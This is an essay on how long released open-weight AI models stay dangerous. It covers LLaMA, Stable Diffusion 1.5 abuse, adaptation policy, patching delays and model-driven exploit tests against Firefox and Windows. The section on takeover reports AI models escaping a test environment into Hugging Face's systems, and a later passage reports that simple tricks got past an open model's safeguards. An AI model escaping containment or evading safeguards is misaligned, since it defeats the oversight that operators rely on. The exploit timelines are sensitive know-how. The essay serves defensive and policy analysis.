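Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta warning of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations.

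Outsiders improved LLaMA almost at once. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had got it running on a laptop. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford described spending less than $600 to train LLaMA's smallest version to follow instructions. The senators' predictions are harder to check. Criminals have used language models for fraud and spam since then, but nobody seems to have publicly traced a major attack to LLaMA, and most people who misused it would have left no sign of which model they had used.

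Meta published Llama 2 openly in July 2023, less than five months after the weights of the original LLaMA leaked. If Meta would have done this anyway, the leak mainly gave people access a few months earlier. But the leak may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2 by showing how much outside programmers would do with the weights.

At least one group kept using an early Llama after better models were available. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some from a military institute, described a tool for military intelligence built on a version with 13 billion weights. Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters reported this in *Chinese Researchers Develop AI Model for Military Use on Back of Meta's Llama*. Meta replied that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. The researchers could probably have used something newer, including Chinese models, but they evidently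 found the old one good enough.

Hardly anyone now has a reason to choose the original LLaMA. Its successors have lost ground too. According to Constellation Research, Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as all the Llama models combined.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, is the clearest case of a model that people kept misusing after newer ones appeared. Runway published it in October 2022, although its partner Stability AI had been holding it back because regulators and the public had raised concerns about illegal images. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's copy, then withdrew the request.

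The concerns were already realistic. A month earlier, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo had told the White House that people were using the previous version to make pornography, some of it depicting real people.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces images of child sexual abuse and gets them taken down, published *How AI Is Being Abused to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Its analysts had found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Most of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

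The IWF's count doesn't show which model produced each image. But in December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images in general, although it was 14 months old and Stability AI had published two newer generations. Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the collection from which the model's training data came, and recommended that websites stop distributing versions of 1.5 that lacked added safeguards.

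Stability AI's next version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, could make larger images, but the company had filtered explicit pictures out of the model's training data. People who wanted such pictures had good reason to stay with 1.5. A newer model makes an older one redundant only if it is at least as good at what people want, and people who misuse models may want a capability that the developer has deliberately removed.

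Runway took the model off Hugging Face in August 2024. Other people had copies, and one group uploaded a mirror to the same site under a different account. In 2025 the mirror was among the site's more popular image generators. The removal probably caused more trouble for people whose software relied on the old address than for anyone who wanted the model for abuse.

By then, people had also built many other models on it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 public variants of image models altered to depict a particular, identifiable person. In 96% of cases that person was a woman. Some were celebrities, and others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. The variants included versions of both Stable Diffusion models and Flux, a newer family.

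In 2022, someone who wanted convincing images of a specific woman had to adapt a model to her likeness. By 2025, a stranger might already have done this and posted the adapted model, so misusing the same original model took less skill.

Like the original model, variants have remained available after being taken down. Civitai, the site that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as Maiberg (2025) reported for 404 Media in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban still helped somewhat because it removed the variants from the site where most people looked for them.

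The capability needed for this kind of abuse doesn't increase over time. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner needs an image that her friends and colleagues will recognise as her, and a model from 2022 can make one. Better image generators don't make that image less hurtful, and she can't protect herself from it as she could protect a computer by updating its software.

Offenders do adopt newer models when those models offer something new. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own makes only still images. Offenders used newer models to make video and kept using the older ones for stills.

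Version 1.5 may have added little harm under the formula for added harm. Version 1.4 had been public since August 2022 and could do much the same things, so the first release in the series deserves most of the scrutiny. Nobody knows how soon another developer would have published an equally capable model, but several groups released capable open image models during 2023, so a year is a reasonable guess. If so, Stability AI and its partners brought this abuse forward by about a year, and images made in that year may circulate for much longer. If they had held the model back, schools, police and lawmakers would have had another year to prepare, but would then have faced the same problem unless the other developers had also filtered explicit images out of their training data.

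## Which weaknesses can defenders close, and how fast?

Advance warning of a dangerous model helps only if people use the time to make themselves harder to harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed building policy around such warnings. She thinks governments can't keep a dangerous ability from criminals and terrorists for good, but can often delay its spread and use the delay to prepare.

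### Denying access or using the delay

A government can track who is building the most powerful AI by watching a handful of companies, because the cost of training the strongest model keeps rising. Stopping novices from breaking into the power grid is harder, because it means controlling a fixed capability, a level of ability that stays dangerous however far the frontier moves. This gets harder every year as the cost of reaching any given level falls.

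Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During it, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage defensive software built on the newest models, and plan the recovery from a large cyberattack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these ideas as sketches and says she isn't an expert in either field.

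Governments can lengthen the buffer at both ends. The buffer ends later if developers keep their strongest models private for longer, and Toner supports that kind of limited delay. Better forecasting makes it start earlier. If experts foresee a capability six months before the first closed model has it, and an open model matches that model five months later, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five.

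*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the case that she was answering. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat dangerous AI much like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That means tracking advanced chips, guarding unpublished weights against theft, and pushing companies to build in safeguards.

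Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers. They would restrict one that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and they think AI meets both conditions in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A virus copies itself while researchers are still working on a treatment. Infrastructure software often goes unpatched for years or even decades, because the system can't stop running, the software's maker has closed, or other equipment needs the old version. They contrast this with Chrome, whose frequent updates make it more resilient.

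They write that once somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model, people can exploit them indefinitely, just as they could a published recipe for a biological weapon. They suggest an international agreement never to publish a model that matches an expert virologist.

In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. Toner says that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. The two sides differ over what happens when the delay ends. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how a ban on virologist models would keep working as training costs fall, and Toner doesn't explain what to do when defenders need longer than the buffer, as they easily could when developing vaccines against many viruses.

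In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect restrictions to gain a few months at most. They call the approach brittle because a single advance that makes training cheaper could undo it. They prefer to spread defences across society, and they explain why governments seldom do. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that trying to keep models from bad actors may divert money from these wider defences.

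These are good arguments for preparing, but they also cast doubt on how much preparation will happen. If governments are as bad at it as Kapoor and Narayanan think, they will waste much of any buffer, and the delay will mostly postpone the harm. The buffers are also short. In June 2026 Uren urged governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with comparable hacking ability, though few people have the hardware to run it.

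Toner accepts that her strategy may fail. If AI advances very quickly, governments might face several new threats at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about how they would cope. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Z.ai has since come close to doing that by training GLM-5.3 from the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. It announced the result and at first gave the new model only to selected security companies, so defenders had some warning. A criminal group with the same skills and computing power would have given them no warning. Defenders who plan around what a model can do on the day of its release may therefore have less time than they think.

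### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes where defenders can intervene once they accept that a capability will spread. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, by making dangerous use harder or less attractive (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence), or limiting the damage when it succeeds (remedy).

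Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages designed to trick a particular person. He sends them to staff at an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal documents he can sell to a foreign government. Avoidance here includes the company keeping its employees' names and contact details off public websites, which makes the attack harder, and the threat of prosecution, which may put him off.

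If he sends the emails anyway, the company can train its staff and use software that flags suspicious messages. It can also let very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. It can plant misleading documents among the files, which makes the real ones less useful to the buyer if he still gets them. Files also leave out a lot of practical knowledge that the company's engineers have, so the government can reduce the damage further by giving those engineers less reason to work for the buyer.

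None of these measures requires finding out which model wrote the emails or persuading anyone to delete it. They make d larger than zero in the formula for added harm. Some take much longer than others. The company could take down its staff directory in an afternoon, but reorganising access to its files might take months, and it would have to keep repeating the training as it hired new people.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Knowing about a danger isn't enough, since governments took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely known.

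### Why publishing a software flaw is a special case

Security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, after giving the maker time to fix them. In 2019 several teams used similar reasoning to justify publishing text generators like GPT-2, saying that determined criminals would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publishing works for software flaws but often fails elsewhere.

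Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw by themselves, so keeping it secret wouldn't have protected people for long.

Weaknesses in locks can be harder to close. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in every building that used them. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

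Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing AI research will make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than code.

They were writing in 2020, before models were good at finding software flaws. A model that can find them fits the software case better than a text generator does. Just Security, an online journal, argues that people can use such a model almost as readily to patch software as to attack it, and that other kinds of risk may need a different response. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated programs have been better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years. Many of these programs were available for anyone to download, and they became standard tools for defenders.

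A report of a flaw shows the software's maker what to change, but a released model helps defenders only if they run it on their own systems, check what it finds and make the repairs. Aspen Digital (2026) finds that checking and repairing now hold defenders back more than finding flaws does. A large software company can do all this, but a small water company probably can't, and attackers can use the same model against both.

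### Five kinds of target

Whether a released model stays dangerous therefore depends on what people can attack with it. The table sorts targets by the repair they would need and gives rough estimates of how long each repair would take with a determined effort.

| Target | What a repair would be | Who must make it | How long it takes | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating software | A new version | The software's maker | Days to weeks | Yes, for that flaw |
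| Industrial, medical and legacy systems | A patch, isolation from other networks, or replacement | The manufacturer and each operator | Months to decades | Usually, if nobody reconnects an isolated machine |
| Procedures such as identity checks | A stricter check | Each bank, company or agency | Weeks to years | Until attackers get round it |
| Human judgement | Training, warnings and new habits | Almost everyone | Years, and never complete | Only with regular reminders |
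| Human biology | Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment | Scientists, manufacturers, health services and the public | Months to decades, if one is possible | It depends on the disease |

Browsers, phones and websites are the easiest to repair because one company can fix a flaw for millions of people. A fix to a website can take effect at once. But new flaws keep turning up, so the company has to go on finding and fixing them.

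Factories, power stations and water companies can't restart their equipment whenever a patch comes out, because every change takes planning, testing and downtime. In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) examined 1,391 flaws that the US government lists as known to have been used in real attacks. They estimated that 65% could affect software used at industrial sites, although they relied on a language model to sort the products. Only 13% of all 1,391 flaws came with specific instructions from the product's maker that an operator could follow instead of patching. Huff and colleagues worked out their own instructions for 198 flaws, and most often recommended separating the vulnerable equipment from other networks.

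Many operators already rely on keeping industrial equipment separate from the internet, but that protects nothing once an attacker gets through or somebody connects the equipment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 68,243 industrial ones. Some were decoys set up by security researchers. Others were running software with critical flaws that had been public for years. Some used Modbus, a communication standard that doesn't check who is sending a command. Those devices are working as designed, so there is no coding error to correct.

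A patch to a medical device can interrupt a patient's treatment, so manufacturers test it at length first. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) adds that patients hold hospitals responsible for security, that manufacturers do little after selling a device, and that neither hospitals nor manufacturers have full control. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) studied medical image servers that are reachable from the internet. Some had recent vulnerabilities and others had years-old ones, which suggests that their owners patch in response to problems rather than on a schedule.

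In June 2026 the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies warned that AI would transform hacking within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) singles out operational systems with long update cycles and old systems that no longer get support. Many of these will still be unpatched when the next open model comes out, so isolating them is often the only thing an operator can do in time.

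Changing a procedure is technically simple. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. A company can protect itself by telling staff to call back on a known number before they send money. It could introduce that rule within a week, but every other company has to do the same, and some won't until they have lost money. Attackers will also look for a way round the rule, perhaps by taking over the executive's phone number.

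Outside a company there may be no procedure to change, so a man who gets a call from someone who sounds like his daughter has to decide for himself whether to believe the caller. Trusting a familiar voice is a useful habit that people can't simply drop. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that teaching people to doubt what they see and hear could also make them distrust true information. Software might detect fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls, and it would wrongly flag some real voices.

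For an infectious disease, a vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, but scientists have to develop it, factories have to make it and most people have to take it. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and defenders can also try to block access to each of those.

Calling a target simply patchable or unpatchable is therefore misleading. An old phone that no longer gets updates belongs with the legacy systems, even though it runs a browser. An unpatchable industrial controller may be fairly safe if its operator keeps it off the internet. Where defenders cannot remove a weakness, they may still be able to make an attack harder to carry out or easier to recover from.

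### The slowest target that matters

These repairs take such different amounts of time that the average repair time is a poor guide to how long a released model will stay dangerous. Suppose people use a model to do 10 units of harm a month. Nine come from attacks on self-updating software, and defenders halve that harm every three months. The other unit comes from attacks on industrial systems, where halving the harm takes five years.

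The total falls from 10 units a month to 1.4 in the first year, but it takes another year and a half to halve again because most of the remaining harm comes from attacks on industrial systems. Every later halving takes about five years. If no equal model ever appears, the release adds about 126 units of harm in total. Attacks on industrial systems account for 87 of them, though they caused only a tenth of the harm at the start. A prediction based on the average rate of repair, weighted by each target's share of the initial harm, would have been only 48 units.

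How quickly a released model's danger declines therefore depends on the slowest target to be secured among those that attackers can reach and where an attack would do serious harm. A forgotten office printer might stay vulnerable forever without making the model much of a threat. The example also optimistically assumes that criminals who can no longer break into browsers give up. If some of them turn to hospitals and water companies, harm there could rise even as total harm falls.

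Slow repairs keep the capability dangerous for longer, but they don't necessarily increase the harm that one release adds. If another developer would have published an equal model four months later, the release adds about 27 units of harm, and the other 83 would have occurred without it. Only four of the 27 come from attacks on industrial systems.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai also say in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that whether a model is too dangerous to publish depends partly on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore be acceptable in 2028. But once weights are published, people anywhere can immediately download them and attack whichever country has the weakest defences, so resilience in China or the United States isn't enough to make a release safe.

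### Models that act against human control

Toner applies her argument only to people who misuse AI, not to the danger that AI systems escape human control, often called takeover. People have a lot of experience adapting to the misuse of new tools, she writes, but none living with machines more capable than they are. She is much less hopeful that adapting would work in that case.

Defence might work if people lost control of AI gradually. Bernardi and colleagues consider a future in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval and audits, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers. All of these measures depend on people noticing the problem while they can still act.

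In August 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a hostile superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to act, so a takeover might come without warning. He expects human criminals to be less careful. He thinks they will probably cause smaller disasters first, and that governments will then ban open-weight models. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come before a huge one. A ban would also not remove the copies that people already had.

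Alexander nevertheless thinks open models add only a limited risk of takeover. He writes that closed models have been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay ahead. If closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend, people can use those six months to learn what open models will soon be able to do and prepare for it. After that, defenders will still have the stronger AI. Toner has heard a similar argument about misuse, and thinks stronger AI can protect people from weaker AI to some extent in some cases.

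Alexander's claim depends on closed models being aligned, and he says nobody currently knows how to achieve that. Aspen Digital recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had to investigate with an open model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests. The incident was far from a takeover, but the danger came from closed models.

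Six months might also be too short. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause a loss of control by setting loose one sufficiently capable AI agent without safeguards. In their example, the agent uses robots to spread biological weapons. Even if an aligned model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test and manufacture it, then give it to billions of others.

Concordia AI and Z.ai exclude loss of control from the risks their framework assesses because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai publishes its own models' weights, so it has an interest in that judgement, but hardly anyone has evidence either way. If a closed model started acting against its developer, the developer could at least try to shut it down, whereas nobody could shut down every copy of an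 open model.

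## Can software be patched faster than released models can exploit it?

Even browsers and phones, which are the easiest targets to patch, stay exposed until a fix reaches their users. In the meantime, an attacker can use a model to work out which flaw it fixes.

### From discovery to installation

A software flaw goes through four steps before it stops being useful to an attacker. Somebody finds it, a programmer writes a fix, the maker releases a version with the fix, and each user's device installs that version. A zero-day becomes an N-day once the maker has disclosed or fixed it, and remains one as long as some devices lack the fix.

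Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, adds security fixes to the browser's public code before releasing the version that contains them. It describes the fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws, according to Cornelißen's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker who recognises a security fix anyway can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong, while users' browsers are still running the old code. The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in the public code and reaching users.

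Microsoft keeps the code of Windows private and releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. An attacker therefore can't see a fix until the update comes out, and then has to compare the old and new compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. The patch gap lasts from that Tuesday until each computer has installed the update.

Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. A company that installed updates within a few weeks was usually safe.

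### Anthropic's tests

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much language models had shortened those weeks. They took 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code, from versions released in February and March 2026. For each fix, they gave six Claude models the change to the code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the change. The models had no internet access and couldn't see Mozilla's private bug reports. Each model had three attempts per fix.

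A model first had to crash the old engine without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. Each model then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file the engine should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under one hour. Opus 4.8 built two.

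For these 18 fixes, Mozilla released the repaired browser a median of 19 days after publishing the fix. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it.

A few months earlier, Anthropic had thought defenders were ahead. In February 2026 its Opus 4.6 model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to get the model to exploit the flaws it had found, and it succeeded twice. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws was far cheaper than exploiting them, but warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

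Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026. The models got only what an attacker would have on the day of the patch. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system with 18 of the flaws. It was also the only model tested that took full control of the computer from an ordinary user's account, which it did with eight of the flaws for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

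Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and it had rated 14 of the 21 as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. A company that patches such flaws last is relying on ratings that Microsoft calibrated to human attackers.

Xiao and colleagues compared these results with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates on companies' computers, probably faster than most companies do themselves. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled computers, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. They estimated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the patch.

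Neither test covered a whole attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, but the real browser also confines each web page to a sandbox, which has little access to the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to choose victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In June, nobody could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could still decide who used it.

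### The same attack with an open model

By October people could download such a model. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the complete Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*). The task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker with that kind of access could steal saved passwords.

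The testers gave the model the version of Firefox then in use, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

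Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model intervened. The testers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, though an attacker running a private copy wouldn't need such tricks.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox experiments, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions, including building a realistic offline copy of the environment. A criminal could perhaps skip much of the research, and a group that attacked Firefox repeatedly would pay for the preparation only once.

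The six successes were also not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same second flaw, which Mozilla had neither fixed nor made public, to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the next attacker would need to find another. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 could combine a published fix with a zero-day, which takes more skill than reading a patch, but not that a published fix is usually enough for an attack.

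Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues warn against concluding much from these failures, because the attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open model. When they wrote, Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Which delay matters most

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University modelled the race between patches and exploits. They found that software that writes exploits helps attackers more than software that writes patches helps defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either kind of software.

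A simplified version shows why. Count days from the moment a fix becomes visible. The exploit is ready on day E and the maker releases the repaired version on day R. After the release, half of the remaining devices install it every s days. If the exploit is ready before the release, the average device is exposed to it for:

(R − E) + s/ln 2

Patching a device involves two waits, first for the update to be released and then for it to be installed. If the exploit appears after the update is released, only devices without the update are exposed.

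| Exploit ready | Repaired version released | Half of remaining devices install every | Average exposure per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 19 | 7 days | 3.4 days |
| Day 1 | Day 19 | 7 days | 28.1 days |
| Day 1 | Day 7 | 7 days | 16.1 days |
| Day 1 | Day 7 | 1 day | 7.4 days |
| Day 1 | Day 0 | 7 days | 9.1 days |
| Day 1 | Day 0 | 1 day | 0.7 days |

Cutting the time to write an exploit from a month to a day increases the exposure about eightfold. Cutting it from a day to an hour adds less than a day of exposure. Attackers have therefore already gained most of what they can from writing exploits faster, while defenders can still gain a great deal by releasing and installing fixes sooner. Writing the fix faster doesn't change the table, because its times are measured from when the fix becomes visible, but it does help against zero-days that attackers are already using.

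Firefox and Chrome both now ship updates weekly. Even if Mozilla included every fix in the next weekly update, a fix that became public on a random day would wait three and a half days on average, longer than any of GLM-5.3's successful attacks took. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

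Fixes are hard to keep private. Open-source programmers review one another's changes in public, and they have to tell other projects that use the same code. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a maintainer whose AI agents could locate a flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, the software's maker has to keep its existence secret as well as the fix, and probably can't do so for long.

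### What defenders have repaired

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, with its own models. In *a year to fix security*, jyn writes that both programmes worked with companies, foundations and governments, and later became paid products.

Mozilla has published the fullest account of the results, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Firefox 150 alone contained fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of them rated high severity. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

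Mozilla can give a bug a high rating without evidence of a working attack, because it rates the bug by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. An attacker usually needs several such bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection, so each fix may break many possible combinations. It is hard to say how many real attacks the 271 fixes prevented.

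Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by abusing the same feature of its design, so Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing each case separately. According to Mozilla's records, Mythos Preview repeatedly tried that route and failed, which is some of the best evidence that defence works. A change like this protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Xiao and colleagues similarly recommend rewriting important parts of programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent common memory errors. But Mozilla says it can't halt all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

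Other software makers have also been publishing far more flaws. Epoch AI counts the serious flaws that 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, have reported in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the highest monthly count was about 490. It was around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Much of the rise is probably due to better tools, and some to greater interest in looking for flaws. The count leaves out flaws that people have found but not disclosed.

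Each fix shows attackers where to look for a flaw in software that hasn't yet been updated. A browser maker can send out 423 fixes in a few updates, but a hospital's IT department may have to test every update to dozens of programs before installing it. Glasswing and Daybreak may have made that department's job harder in the summer of 2026, while making the software it would eventually run much safer.

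In November OpenAI automated more of the patching. One run of its new model for security work cost $1.2 million and produced tested patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. That is less than $1,300 per flaw, about what GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost. But Linux's maintainers still had to review the results. OpenAI had sent them 304 of the most serious findings, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

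### Do flaws run out?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws and defenders keep removing them, a released model should eventually find none. Mozilla predicts this in *The zero-days are numbered*, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Until recently, automated tools missed flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could spend months looking for one such flaw, while a defender had to find them all. A model that finds whatever an expert can removes the attacker's advantage. Mozilla adds that Mythos Preview found nothing in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found, and takes this as a sign that stronger models won't reveal new kinds of flaw.

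Older research gives less reason for confidence. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined the records of four operating systems and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer flaws as the systems aged. He argued that if attackers were unlikely to find the flaws that defenders found, announcing and fixing them might do little good and could help attackers target people who hadn't updated.

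In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find that, over seven and a half years, people reported flaws at a significantly declining rate in the original code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. But the decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. At that pace, more than three quarters of the flaws in a program today would still be there in a year.

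RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. The flaws remained unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them in a given year. In a 2017 study of more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20%. If the rate is low, a defender is less likely to remove the flaw that an attacker is using.

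All these studies measured people, who look in different places and have different skills. When thousands of people run the same model on the same program, they are much more likely to find the same flaws. A third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI found were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. That is far more overlap than RAND's figure would suggest, although it doesn't measure how often attackers rediscover flaws. More overlap weakens Rescorla's objection, because a defender who fixes the flaws GLM-5.3 can find is fixing the ones an attacker would find with it.

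To estimate how many flaws are left, a defender can search twice with equal effort. Suppose each search finds the same share of the flaws still present. If the first search finds n₁ and the second finds n₂, the number there at the start was:

n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* describes a way to estimate how many flaws a program contains from the drop in the number found between one search and the next, and attributes it to the security researcher Dan Geer. If one team finds 80 flaws and a second finds 60 more, the program started with about 320, so about 180 remain. If an AI system found 800 and then another 720, the program would have started with about 8,000. Defenders therefore can't tell how many flaws remain from the first search alone, and need to know how quickly the number found falls in later searches.

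Nobody seems to have published a clean series of equal searches with one model, so the evidence from late 2026 is indirect. Firefox has the longest record. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). A release four weeks earlier had fixed 76 (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026).

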